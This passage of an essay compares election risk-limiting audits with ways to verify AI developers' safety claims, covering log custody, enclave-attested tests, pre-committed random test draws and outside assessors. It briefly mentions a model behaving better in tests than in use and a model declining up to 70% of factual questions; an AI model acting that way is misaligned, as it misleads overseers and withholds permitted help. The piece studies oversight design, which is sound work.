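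Defenders of the machines have better arguments. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), participants who were required to compare their printouts with a list made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests, so people can check their ballots accurately when they have to. David Becker, whose Center for Election Innovation & Research held the contract for Georgia's study, pointed out that touchscreens prevent errors common on hand-marked ballots, such as choosing too many candidates. He also noted that having some kind of paper record let the state recount the 2020 presidential race by hand, which its earlier machines would not have allowed. Groves (2026), in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*, reports no indication that anyone has tampered with the state's machines during an election.

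In July 2026 Raffensperger added that, in a check of ballot images from the June runoff, every error came from a hand-marked ballot, according to The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). This favors printed ballots, since scanners read them more reliably. But the check would not catch a printed ballot that misstates the voter's choice, because its image and the count would agree.

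Appel and colleagues seem right about what the evidence can prove, though their objection is much stronger in some contests than in others. At the 6.6% reporting rate from Michigan, an attacker who overturned a ten-point margin among two million voters would provoke about 7,000 complaints, and someone would probably investigate. Overturning a one-point margin would provoke about 700, spread over the whole state. In a small local race there might be none. Hand-marked ballots produce more errors, but those errors are scattered and an audit can measure their effect, whereas an audit can't detect that a ballot was misprinted.

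Political argument in Georgia has centered on the QR codes instead. Legislators voted to ban them starting in July 2026, then postponed the ban until 2028. Weeks before the midterms, the director of the Republican-controlled State Election Board wrote to the US attorney general, asking the Justice Department to intervene. The board's only Democrat called this preparation for a challenge to results that Republicans might dislike, and Raffensperger's office accused the board of trying to cause chaos. Scanners that read the plain text would satisfy critics of the codes but not Appel and colleagues, who doubt the text as well.

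### Seven swing states

Greenhalgh and Jefferson examined the checks that the seven presidential swing states carried out after the November 2024 election. They found that most of the checks did not give strong evidence for the result, though they do not dispute who won.

| State | What people checked | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | About 42,000 ballots by hand, 1.2% of those cast | Two counties did nothing because party chairs named no counters |
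| Georgia | Mostly machine-printed ballots | No compliance audit or basic ballot accounting first; findings not binding |
| Michigan | No statewide report by July 2025 | Checks take place after certification |
| Nevada | Printouts from touchscreen machines | No duty to finish before certification; findings not binding |
| North Carolina | About 260,800 ballots by hand | Officials often dismissed mismatches as likely hand-count errors |
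| Pennsylvania | 31,307 mainly hand-marked ballots by hand, 0.44% of those cast | Counties may recount by machine instead; separate sampling audit covered only the state treasurer's race |
| Wisconsin | 370,230 ballots, about 11% of those cast | Results came four months after the certification deadline; no escalation |

Georgia, Nevada and Pennsylvania say they conduct risk-limiting audits, but Greenhalgh and Jefferson conclude that none of them does. Part of that verdict depends on their view that a ballot is trustworthy only if the voter marked it by hand, so a reader who accepts printed ballots can reject that part. It is harder to dismiss the objections that an audit can't change the result, or that it starts before anyone has checked that all the ballots are there. Wisconsin shows why audits shouldn't be judged by size, since it counted by far the largest share of its ballots but did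 so too late to correct anything.

### Ballots that nobody can find

Ballots go missing even in well-run elections. The manifest may list 500 ballots in a box that holds 498, and the random draw may select one of the missing two. If auditors replaced missing ballots with new draws, anyone could protect a wrong result by destroying the ballots that contradicted it.

Auditors count a missing ballot in the way that most hurts the reported winner. In a polling audit, they treat it as a vote for the loser, which multiplies the score by 0.90 in the 55–45 contest.

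In a comparison audit, the effect of a missing ballot depends on the machine's record of it. If the record shows a vote for the winner, auditors assume the ballot was for the runner-up, which is the worst error a machine can make. Under Lindeman and Stark's pencil-and-paper rule, with a 10% risk limit and a 5% margin, one such ballot raises the sample from 96 ballots to 236. If the record already shows a vote for the runner-up, the missing ballot doesn't change the sample size.

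If too many ballots are missing, an audit cannot confirm the winner. Suppose the winner leads by 500 votes. Each missing ballot that the machine recorded for the winner might have been a vote for the runner-up, which would shrink the lead by two. If 250 such ballots are missing, the lead might be zero, and no sample of the remaining ballots can rule that out.

Under this rule, hiding ballots can't help a false winner. But the rule also gives the losing side's allies a reason to hide some, since a few missing ballots could force a full count, and a few hundred could leave the true winner of a close race unconfirmed. Custody records have to guard against both.

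### Who keeps an AI system's records

For most claims about AI systems, the developer creates the record, stores it and chooses which parts outsiders may read. Rivest's thought experiment shows why this is a problem. An adversary who could rewrite the software that stores a chatbot's conversations could delete every conversation that ended in dangerous medical advice. A random sample of the remaining conversations would then support the claim that such advice is rare. The record can also be biased by accident. If the logging software fails whenever a conversation crashes, the log will lack exactly the cases a reviewer should see.

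Third-party assessment has not solved this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who give assessors more access can strongly influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

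An outside custodian could take the place of the locked ballot box. As soon as a conversation ended, the developer's servers would send the custodian a copy. The custodian would number it, record the time and accept no later changes. Auditors would draw their sample from the custodian's copies. To keep the custodian from reading the conversations, the developer could encrypt the copies or send only a fingerprint of each one.

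This protects conversations only after the custodian receives them, so someone also needs an independent count of how many conversations took place, as the pollbook provides in an election. That count might come from billing records or from a tally kept by the cloud company that hosts the model. Outsiders would have to trust that the custodian and the developer were not colluding. If the custodian holds readable copies, private conversations could also leak from there.

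Another approach is to give each user a receipt. With every answer, the developer's server would send a digital signature covering the question, the answer, the time and the model version. Anyone can check the signature against the developer's public key, and only the developer can produce it. If a conversation were later missing from the log or recorded differently there, the user could prove it, whereas a Georgia voter with a misprinted card has no proof of the error.

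Receipts expose deletions only if people keep them and compare them with the log, and most people won't. Suppose 1% of users do. If a developer deletes 1,000 conversations, about ten users will have proof, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 23,000. If the developer deletes only five, the chance that nobody has proof is 95%. When the claim is that failures are extremely rare, deleting five conversations may be enough to hide the evidence against it. Users who suffered harm might be more likely to keep their receipts, which would make detection more likely, but they would have to be willing to reveal the conversation.

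### Test runs inside sealed hardware

Some computer chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The chip can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves and attestations to test an AI model when the developer won't reveal the model and the testers won't reveal their questions.

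The enclave starts and creates an encryption key, and the chip attests to both the software and the key. The developer and the testers check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model, the testers encrypt their questions and scoring program, and both send their files to the enclave, which alone can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to fingerprints of the model and test.

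When someone later talks to the model, a second enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log, so the developer can't test one model and quietly offer another. The enclave sends each answer with a signed record linking the question, the answer, the model and the score. The user could take this record to a regulator as evidence that the test had missed something.

The prototype worked on a small scale. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three tests, after compressing the model to fit. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The rates of toxic answers were similar (2.4% and 2.6%). The enclave was about 110 times slower and cost about 48 times as much, $5.80 instead of $0.12 for 100,000 tokens (the word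 fragments that models process). The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut the extra cost to as little as five times. But in mid-2025 those chips couldn't be combined into one enclave, which ruled out models too big for a single chip.

Everyone still has to trust the company that made the hardware, in this case Amazon. Running the same test on several companies' enclaves would let skeptics choose which attestation to believe, but the model or the questions could then leak from more places. If the developer offers the full model but tests a compressed version, outsiders also have to accept that the two behave alike.

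Attestation has a more basic limitation, which Rivest pointed out for voting machines. Proof that a machine runs the approved software isn't proof that the software is correct. An attestation shows that a particular program gave a particular model its score. The program may score answers incorrectly, and the model may behave better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen's cars did. So attestation verifies the system rather than the result. For the record to work more like a ballot box, the enclave would have to sign and keep every transcript, so that people could draw some at random and judge the answers for themselves. That would be a small addition to the design, since the enclave already signs individual answers for users.

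### Missing log entries

The rule for missing ballots also applies to AI safety claims, so any record that the developer can't produce counts as a failure. Suppose a developer claims that more than 99% of a model's 10,000 test answers were acceptable, but 40 transcripts are missing. The claim allows fewer than 100 failures, and the missing transcripts count as 40 of them, so it holds only if fewer than 60 of the remaining answers were bad.

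Missing records undermine claims about very rare failures far more easily. If a service handles 10 million conversations, a rate below one in 100,000 allows fewer than 100 failures. Losing 100 records, or 0.001% of the log, is enough to make the claim impossible to confirm. Many losses would be innocent, but if users deleted just 1% of their conversations, 100,000 records would be missing, which is 1,000 times that number.

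A developer could restrict the claim to the conversations it still has, but deletion could then hide failures. It would be better to choose the sample as conversations end, before anyone can delete them, and keep the selected ones for a few weeks with the users' consent. A developer that can't do this could still publish a weaker claim that covers the missing records, such as a failure rate of no more than about 1%. That figure would look much worse than one in 100,000, but it would be the strongest claim the record could support.

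When the claim is that a model is dangerous, the rule works in reverse. If a developer announces that its model broke into 30 of 50 test computers but can't produce the transcripts for 10 of those break-ins, auditors should count only 20 break-ins.

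## Committing to the record before a public random draw

Even a complete record is little use to a skeptic if the people who hold it choose which parts others get to read. Election officials deal with this by settling the results and the ballot manifest before they roll dice to decide which ballots people will check.

### The order of steps

The timetable in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) starts about a month before election day.

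| When | What officials do | What they could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election | Publish the risk limit | Loosen the limit after a close result |
| By the Friday after the election | Choose the contests to audit | Drop a contest whose sample looked bad |
| Day 10 after the election | Counties finish the count and send in the manifest, the cast-vote records and a fingerprint of each | Rewrite the records to suit the sample |
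| Day 13 | Members of the public roll a ten-sided die 20 times or more | Pick a sample that avoids altered ballots |
| Day 13, before midnight | Publish the list of selected ballots | Pull easier ballots instead |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that anyone can compute from a file using a public formula. The most common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single vote in the file produces an unrelated code. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody could find a second file with the same code. Publishing the code commits the publisher to the file, because anyone who gets the file later can check that it is the original. The file can stay private until then, which matters because a cast-vote record sometimes reveals how one person voted.

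Colorado's counties send the files and codes to the Secretary of State, but the rule does not require that office to publish the codes before the dice roll. A candidate who distrusts the office would want the codes published by then, because the office could otherwise accept a new file along with a new code.

Colorado rolls dice for the random seed soon after counties finish counting. In 2025 counties finished on November 14 and the state drew the seed on November 17, according to the Colorado Secretary of State (2025). Yellow Scene (2026), a local magazine, gives July 10 and July 13 as the corresponding dates for this year's primary.

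*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains that the random seed must be chosen last so that people who want to hide a manipulation don't know, when they carry it out, which ballots the auditors will examine. The mathematics also depends on this order. The proof that Fuller and colleagues published in 2026 assumes that a cheat can sort the ballots into batches, label them and write the machine records in any way, but must finish before the auditors draw anything.

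### From a seed to a ballot

Suppose a small town has 1,000 ballots in ten boxes. Its manifest has ten lines.

| Box | Ballots | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1–98 |
| 2 | 112 | 99–210 |
| 3 | 105 | 211–315 |
| 4 | 87 | 316–402 |
| 5 | 120 | 403–522 |
| 6 | 94 | 523–616 |
| 7 | 101 | 617–717 |
| 8 | 110 | 718–827 |
| 9 | 78 | 828–905 |
| 10 | 95 | 906–1,000 |

Ecosyste.ms' *Quick Sampler*, the documentation for a small tool based on a method by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, works through a draw from 1,000 items with the seed abc123. For the first draw, the auditor computes the SHA-256 hash of "abc123,1", which is the seed, a comma and the draw number. The hash is a 64-character number in base 16 that begins e4d62e1e and ends 044cbf2e. Dividing it by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 454, and adding 1 to the remainder gives 455. In the town's manifest, position 455 is the 53rd ballot in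 box 5. For the second draw, the auditor hashes "abc123,2".

The seed is the only random part, so anyone with the seed and the manifest can repeat the calculation and get the same list. The Registrar of Voters in Orange County, California, has published the seed 92657835917072365834 and the name of the program that uses it on its *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* page.

Seeds are long so that nobody can work out in advance which ballots will never be drawn. Three ten-sided dice would give only 1,000 possible seeds. If each seed selected 100 ballots from a million, at least 900,000 ballots could never be drawn, and anyone who ran all 1,000 seeds in advance would know which ballots they could alter without the audit sampling them. Twenty dice give 100 billion billion seeds. Texas planned a ten-digit seed for its first statewide audit in November 2026, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas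 Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). That gives ten billion seeds, which is still enough that any ballot could be drawn.

*Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (Rivest, 2018) improves on the method by giving each ballot a ticket number computed from its own label and the seed. Auditors take the ballots with the lowest numbers and continue up the list if they need a larger sample. Adding or removing ballots doesn't change the order of the others, which would help with a record that keeps growing, such as the log of a chatbot's conversations.

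### How a draw can fail

The simplest failure occurs when someone changes the manifest after the seed is known. Suppose a town official has put forged ballots in box 5 and learns that position 455 will be drawn. The official swaps the lines for boxes 5 and 6. Box 6 now covers positions 403 to 496, so the auditors pull its 53rd ballot instead. Every box still holds the right number of ballots and the total is still 1,000, so only an earlier copy of the manifest, or its fingerprint, would expose the change. Under Rivest's ticket method, reordering the lines would not change which ballots are drawn, but relabeling the ballots would.

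Officials who learn early which ballots will be sampled can cheat without changing the manifest, either by altering ballots outside the sample or by restoring altered ballots within it. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes a similar risk for audits at polling places. If a state announces one seed for all polling places before local staff have stacked their ballots, someone could arrange each stack so that the selected positions hold the votes they want sampled. It may be safer for each polling place to generate its own seed after stacking.

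A seed generated in private also gives observers no assurance, because an official could have checked which ballots it selects before announcing it. Suppose someone has altered 50 of the town's 1,000 ballots, and the audit will draw 59. A fair draw misses all 50 a little less than 5% of the time. An official working alone can try seeds until one misses them, which takes about 21 attempts on average. Rivest notes that a typical laptop computes about a million hashes a second, so the search would take around a thousandth of a second. If the official then announced that seed, every observer who recomputed the list would find it correct, because recomputing only checks that the list follows from the seed, not how the seed was chosen.

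When the same people control both the seed and the data, they can choose any seed, work out which ballots it selects and alter only the others. Colorado separates the two by having counties hold the ballots while the state picks audience members at random to roll the die. State staff roll it only if nobody comes. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) reports that twenty participants at a public event each rolled a die for Georgia's May 2026 audit. In November, randomly picked state employees rolled the dice. Their rolls were just as random, but someone who distrusts the state has more reason to accept a number rolled by members of the public.

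Officials can start an audit before the whole count is finished. In the first of the California pilots, in Marin County in February 2008, Hall and colleagues had polling-place results on February 7 and drew batches from them on February 14. They drew from the mail ballots on February 20, the day those results came in. Each group of ballots needed its own draw after its results were fixed.

The level of detail in the committed record also affects how many ballots auditors must check. In another Marin contest, the county's software could report how many ballots were in each deck of mail ballots, but not how many votes each side got there. The auditors therefore had to assume the worst, that every vote in a deck was reported for the winner but really belonged to the loser, which made the first sample larger.

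### What a manifest costs

If the manifest lists 120 ballots in a box that holds 150, no seed can select the last 30. Officials can't rely on the scanner's count to detect this, because the audit exists to catch scanner errors. Manifest errors about as large as the margin are enough to void the risk limit, so careful officials count the ballots in every box by hand.

Weighing can be much quicker. In *Orange County, CA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit* (Singer and McBurnett, 2018), staff weighed each batch on a precision scale before scanning it. The scale and scanner counts never differed by more than two sheets, and the weighing took almost no extra time. The pilot cost less than $4,000. Its manifest had to list sheets rather than ballots because most ballots had three sheets, which could end up in different batches. Only about one sheet in 2.78 included any given contest, so staff had to pull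 nearly three times as many sheets as they would have with one-sheet ballots.

Orange County's staff were handling those ballots anyway. Where voters feed ballots into a scanner themselves, counting them is a separate job, and Fuller and colleagues estimate that it takes up nearly all the audit time in large states. They propose that officials first measure every box roughly, for example to within 10%, to check that the scanner's figures are in the right range. Officials then choose boxes at random, with larger boxes more likely to be chosen, and count the ballots in those exactly.

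In a simplified example, if boxes with seriously wrong counts held 2% of the listed ballots, a random draw of 228 boxes would miss all of them only 1% of the time. At 500 ballots a box, staff would count 114,000 ballots instead of the 16 million that Californians cast in 2024. The 1% has to come out of the risk limit, so an audit with a 5% limit would have about 4% left for errors in the votes. Fuller and colleagues estimate that their method would make a California polling audit at a three-point margin about 27 times faster. The saving is much larger for a comparison audit, because staff have to read far fewer ballots than in a polling audit.

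Computers can list an AI model's test runs at almost no cost. The difficulty is getting a list that the developer did not write.

### Results that AI developers choose

A developer that announces a test score has often chosen the model version, the test items, how to ask the questions and which runs to publish, so the results can mislead even if every number is accurate.

In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scores came from different methods. Gemini reasoned through each question 32 times, and Google used the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. GPT-4 saw five sample questions and answered once. GPT-4 scored higher when both models used this simpler method, 86.4% to 83.7%, and Gemini scored higher when both made 32 attempts, 90.0% to 87.3%. Google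 published all these figures in its technical report.

Private testing is harder for outsiders to see. The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. Companies can use this data to tune their models to visitors' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

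Even if the 27 versions had been equally good, one would have looked better by luck. If each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it publishes a score only for the version that a company releases, and that the study's simulations wrongly treated the private versions as equally good. The reply has some merit. Testing 27 versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and luck in the selection doesn't inflate the published score if that score uses only votes cast after the choice. But readers of the ranking could not tell that 27 versions had been tested.

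Another problem with Meta's release was that its advertised score of 1417, which earned second place, belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had called the tuned version experimental in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. No earlier model had passed 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch acknowledged this in a revised paper on the day of the announcement, and the funding became widely known in January 2025. Epoch then said that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to most of the solutions.

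Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the group should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that it could check results independently.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch suggested several innocent reasons for the gap, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power and that the two tests used different problem sets. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each mattered, because nobody had publicly fixed the model version, computing budget and problem set beforehand.

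### Committing before an AI test

An AI test could copy the election's order of steps.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model file, the standing instructions that the model receives, and the settings, including the number of attempts per question.
2. A separate group of testers publishes a fingerprint of a large pool of test items and the rules for grading answers.
3. Both sides name a random number that does not exist yet, such as the next public dice roll.
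4. Once the number is out, anyone can compute which items it selects. The testers release only those, and the model answers them.
5. The developer and the testers publish every answer and grade for the selected items.

The developer can't tune the model to the selected items because it commits before anyone knows which they are. The random draw also prevents testers from picking unusually hard items to embarrass the developer or easy ones to please it.

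A fingerprint hides a large model file well, but someone could guess a short instruction and check the guess by hashing it. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the instruction before hashing, and reveal the string later. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the rules must specify which attempt counts. Otherwise, a developer could rerun a question until it got a favorable answer, which would make the commitment worthless. Outsiders also need proof that the model answering the questions is the one that was fingerprinted, which sealed hardware offers.

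The stopping rule can be flexible, because an anytime-valid test lets the developer stop or continue whenever it likes. But the developer must commit to publishing the result if it gives up.

These steps would not have settled the FrontierMath dispute, because a fingerprint proves that the problems haven't changed since a certain date, but not that the developer had never seen them. To show that, the testers need to keep the problems away from the developer, disclose who paid for them and replace them after use.

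### Randomness without dice

Dice work well for an election every year or two but are awkward for a company that tests models every week. Such a company could instead use a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983, and the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a beacon in 2013 that publishes 512 random bits every minute. It signs each number and links it to the one before, so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed.

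Users have to trust the institute not to choose the numbers or leak them early. The League of Entropy, a group of companies and universities, reduces the need for that trust by having its members produce each number jointly, so that a minority of them can't predict or change it.

A beacon is safe only if the parties name the exact minute in advance. Otherwise, a developer could look at the 12:00 and 12:01 numbers and pick the one it preferred, just as the official searched for a lucky seed. Skeptics who trust neither dice nor beacons could hash the dice rolls and the beacon's number together. The dice should be rolled before the beacon's number is published, because someone who already knew the number could choose the rolls to suit it.

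### Plans without commitments

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister their studies by publishing a plan before they collect data. This discourages them from changing the question after seeing the results. An AI developer could also publish its test plan in advance, which would have helped in the Gemini case, where the prompting method determined which model scored higher.

A test plan alone doesn't fix the model or the data. A plan to enter Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena would have covered both the experimental version and the version that ranked 32nd. A developer can also test in private first and write the plan around whatever worked. The public draw limits the benefit of this, since luck on the private items doesn't carry over to new ones.

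A developer could exploit commitments by publishing fingerprints for 27 models, testing them all and revealing only the one that passed. If each model was unsafe and had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 75%. So the public log should number every commitment, and any commitment that the developer never opens should count as a failed test. Auditors can also use the number of commitments to correct for luck. With 27 attempts, the score that an audit has to reach rises from 20 to 540, but the sample only has to be about twice as large.

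## What observers can see and challenge

Choosing ballots by a public dice roll does little to reassure a losing candidate if nobody on the candidate's side can watch what officials do with those ballots.

### Watching an audit in Colorado

Colorado law lets parties, independent candidates and ballot-measure campaigns appoint watchers, who have the right to "witness and verify" each step of an election. In the audit, the first of these steps is the dice roll that generates the random seed. Anyone may attend the roll, and a watcher with a laptop can use the seed to recompute the list of selected ballots.

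In each county, an audit board retrieves the selected ballots, or watches staff retrieve them, and records what each one shows. The county chairs of the major parties nominate the board's members, so the losing party usually has a member reading ballots. The board follows a state guide to interpreting voters' marks, such as a circled name or a crossed-out oval. If the members can't agree on a ballot, the state's software treats it like a missing one and counts it against the reported winner. A stubborn board member can't change the result this way but can make the audit much longer.

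Watchers who think the board has misread a ballot can raise it with the official in charge, but the board decides. They may not touch ballots, interrupt the work, write down ballot numbers or anything else that identifies a voter, or try to find out how someone voted.

Colorado posts the board's reading of each sampled ballot beside the machine's, so outsiders can redo the risk calculation. But a comparison audit also assumes that the cast-vote records add up to the announced totals. A dishonest office could keep two sets of records, an accurate one to compare with the paper and a false one to produce the totals, and every sampled ballot would match. To rule that out, observers need to add up all the records themselves, but publishing them can reveal how people voted.

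### How a published record exposes a voter

An election has to convince the public while keeping each ballot secret, a combination Bernhard and colleagues call uniquely challenging. A cast-vote record carries no name, but people may still be able to work out whose it is. In May 2024 a conservative website published what it said was the primary ballot of Matt Rinaldi, the chairman of the Texas Republican Party. Many Texas counties let people vote at any polling place, and public records list who voted where. If only one person from a precinct voted at a particular place, the ballot with that precinct and place on it must be theirs.

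Publishing full ballot records also makes it possible to buy votes. Suppose a ballot has 15 minor contests, each with two candidates. Since voters can also skip any contest, they can fill in those 15 in more than 14 million ways. A buyer can tell each seller to vote for the buyer's candidate for mayor and to fill in the minor contests in a pattern that nobody else is likely to use. Once officials publish the records, the buyer looks for each pattern and pays only if that ballot has a vote for the buyer's candidate. An employer could use the same method to coerce workers. If the records stay private, the buyer can't check them, so sellers can take the money and vote as they like.

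*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, argues that designers can find "a subtle balance, rather than a trade-off" between the two aims. Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011) proposed one way to strike this balance for paper ballots in *SOBA*.

### How SOBA hides the link between votes

Officials using SOBA publish the cast-vote records separately for each contest. Anyone can add up the file for mayor, but nobody can tell which line in the file for sheriff came from the same ballot, so the vote buyer's pattern disappears. The difficulty is to let auditors find the right lines for a sampled ballot without letting the public find them for every ballot. In outline, it works like this:

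1. For each contest on each ballot, officials hash the ballot's number together with a long random number that they keep secret. The result is a code.
2. They publish one file per contest. Each line has a code and a vote, and officials sort the lines so that their order gives nothing away.
3. Observers add up each file and check that it produces the announced winner.
4. After the dice roll, the auditors pull the selected ballots. For each one, officials reveal its secret numbers. Observers compute the codes, find the matching lines and compare them with the paper.

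The random numbers stop anyone from matching codes to ballots by hashing every ballot number in the county. They have to differ from contest to contest, or a ballot would have the same code in the files for mayor and sheriff.

A cheat can't open one line as two different ballots, because that would mean finding two inputs with the same hash. If a file contains invented lines, either it has more lines than there are ballots or some real ballots have no line. When the auditors draw a ballot with no line, officials can't produce a match, and the auditors count the failure against the reported winner. The random sample therefore tests the links as well as the votes, which also deals with an office that keeps two sets of records.

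SOBA protects ballot secrecy only partly. Observers see the whole of each sampled ballot, though the sample is a few hundred ballots rather than all of them. Election staff still know which published votes came from which ballot. Ranked contests also weaken secrecy, because eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 different orders, so a vote buyer could ask for an unusual order in a single contest and use it to recognize the voter's ballot.

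### Letting the loser file a count

Colorado's watchers and SOBA's observers can check only what officials have recorded. In the contested audit that Fuller and colleagues proposed in 2024, each candidate's representatives read the ballots and file their own list of what each one shows.

Suppose the official list has the winner ahead by 5,050 votes to 4,950, and the loser's representatives file a list that puts the loser ahead by 5,010 to 4,990. The two lists must disagree about at least 60 ballots. The auditors pull one of those ballots and discard whichever list it contradicts. A strict auditor can settle a dispute among any number of lists with one ballot fewer than there are lists, so one is enough here. An auditor who allows for honest mistakes checks a few more. The ordinary comparison audit would need 598 ballots at this margin, even with no mismatches.

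Fuller and colleagues prove two guarantees, each subject to a small chance of error that the auditors set in advance. If the election has a clear winner and at least one list contains only readings that the ballots support, the audit names that winner. If at least one list gives exactly the possible readings of every ballot, the audit does not name a losing candidate. Both guarantees hold even if a cheater writes all the other lists, decides how auditors read every ambiguous mark and hides some of the sampled ballots.

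The guarantees require one honest list, and they don't cover a contest so close that ambiguous marks decide it. A list may record a half-filled oval as "Smith or blank", and if the outcome depends on which reading is right, the contest has no winner under this method.

I find the audit model most useful for AI because it requires critics to point to specific errors. A candidate who says the count was rigged has to name the ballots that officials misread, and anyone can look at them. A critic of an AI developer could likewise name a transcript that the developer graded wrongly, but would have to read the transcripts first.

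### What AI developers keep secret

An election has one secret, the link between a voter and a vote, but an AI developer has several. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Users' conversations are private. Some findings are themselves dangerous, since a transcript proving that a model can help build a weapon also contains that help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists commercially sensitive information, such as details of training and computing power.

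SOBA's approach would protect some of this. A developer could publish a grade and a code for every test transcript, so that anyone could add up the grades. It could then show only the sampled transcripts to observers who have agreed to keep them confidential. The weights and commercial secrets need a different approach, and outsiders currently get access to them in several ways.

| Access | What outsiders examine | Who can repeat the check | What everyone else takes on trust |
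|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model's answers | Anyone with an account | That the company gives every user the same model |
| Tests by a rival company | The released model, sometimes with filters relaxed | The rival | That the rival reported everything it found |
| Contracted assessor | Internal documents or models | Nobody, unless the company agrees | That the company handed over everything relevant |
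| Evaluators inside the company | Internal tools, data and staff | Nobody, unless the company agrees | The same, plus the evaluators' own judgment |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A score and the fingerprints behind it | Anyone with a computer | That the test measures what it should |

The public interface is the only one of these that critics can use without asking permission. But they can't use it to test models that a company keeps for internal use, and their tests reveal little about the company's own testing. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

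Rival AI companies are the closest equivalent to an opposing party's election observers, because they gain from finding fault. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's released models. Anthropic found two OpenAI models too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. But the two companies are less opposed than rival candidates, because both want the public to trust AI.

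Contracted assessors see more, but the company largely sets the terms. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, drew on internal models and raw reasoning from four companies. Each company could withdraw partway through or remove non-public information about itself. METR flagged a removal only when it judged the loss highly relevant to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR from a single internal document. Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it removed nothing, and no conclusion changed.

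Evaluators inside the company can see more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

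### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the usual illustration, a colorblind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them. A friend wants to prove that the colors differ without saying which ball is which. The colorblind person hides the balls behind their back, chooses at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

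For an AI test, the developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then runs the model on the test and produces a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted model's answers earn the announced score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike hardware attestation, this doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker. The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

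The proof also can't show that the scoring rule is sensible or that the developer never trained on the questions. It suits claims about a model's answers, but many disputes are about what happened inside the company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want assessments to state how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. (They call the assessments audits, though random sampling isn't what defines them.)

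- **AAL-1** is a time-limited look at a particular system. It matches the best practice at the start of 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all advanced AI.
- **AAL-2** gives assessors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers the company as a whole. It is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
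- **AAL-4** would involve continuous checking that can rule out serious deception by the company. Like AAL-3, it was still out of reach when the paper appeared.

A risk-limiting audit aims at something like the top of this scale, since its guarantee holds even if the voting machines report wrong results. The assurance levels rise as assessors see more and assume less, but the public still receives the assessors' conclusion. In an election audit, an observer can see a few hundred ballots and check the conclusion personally.

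### METR's assessment of Anthropic

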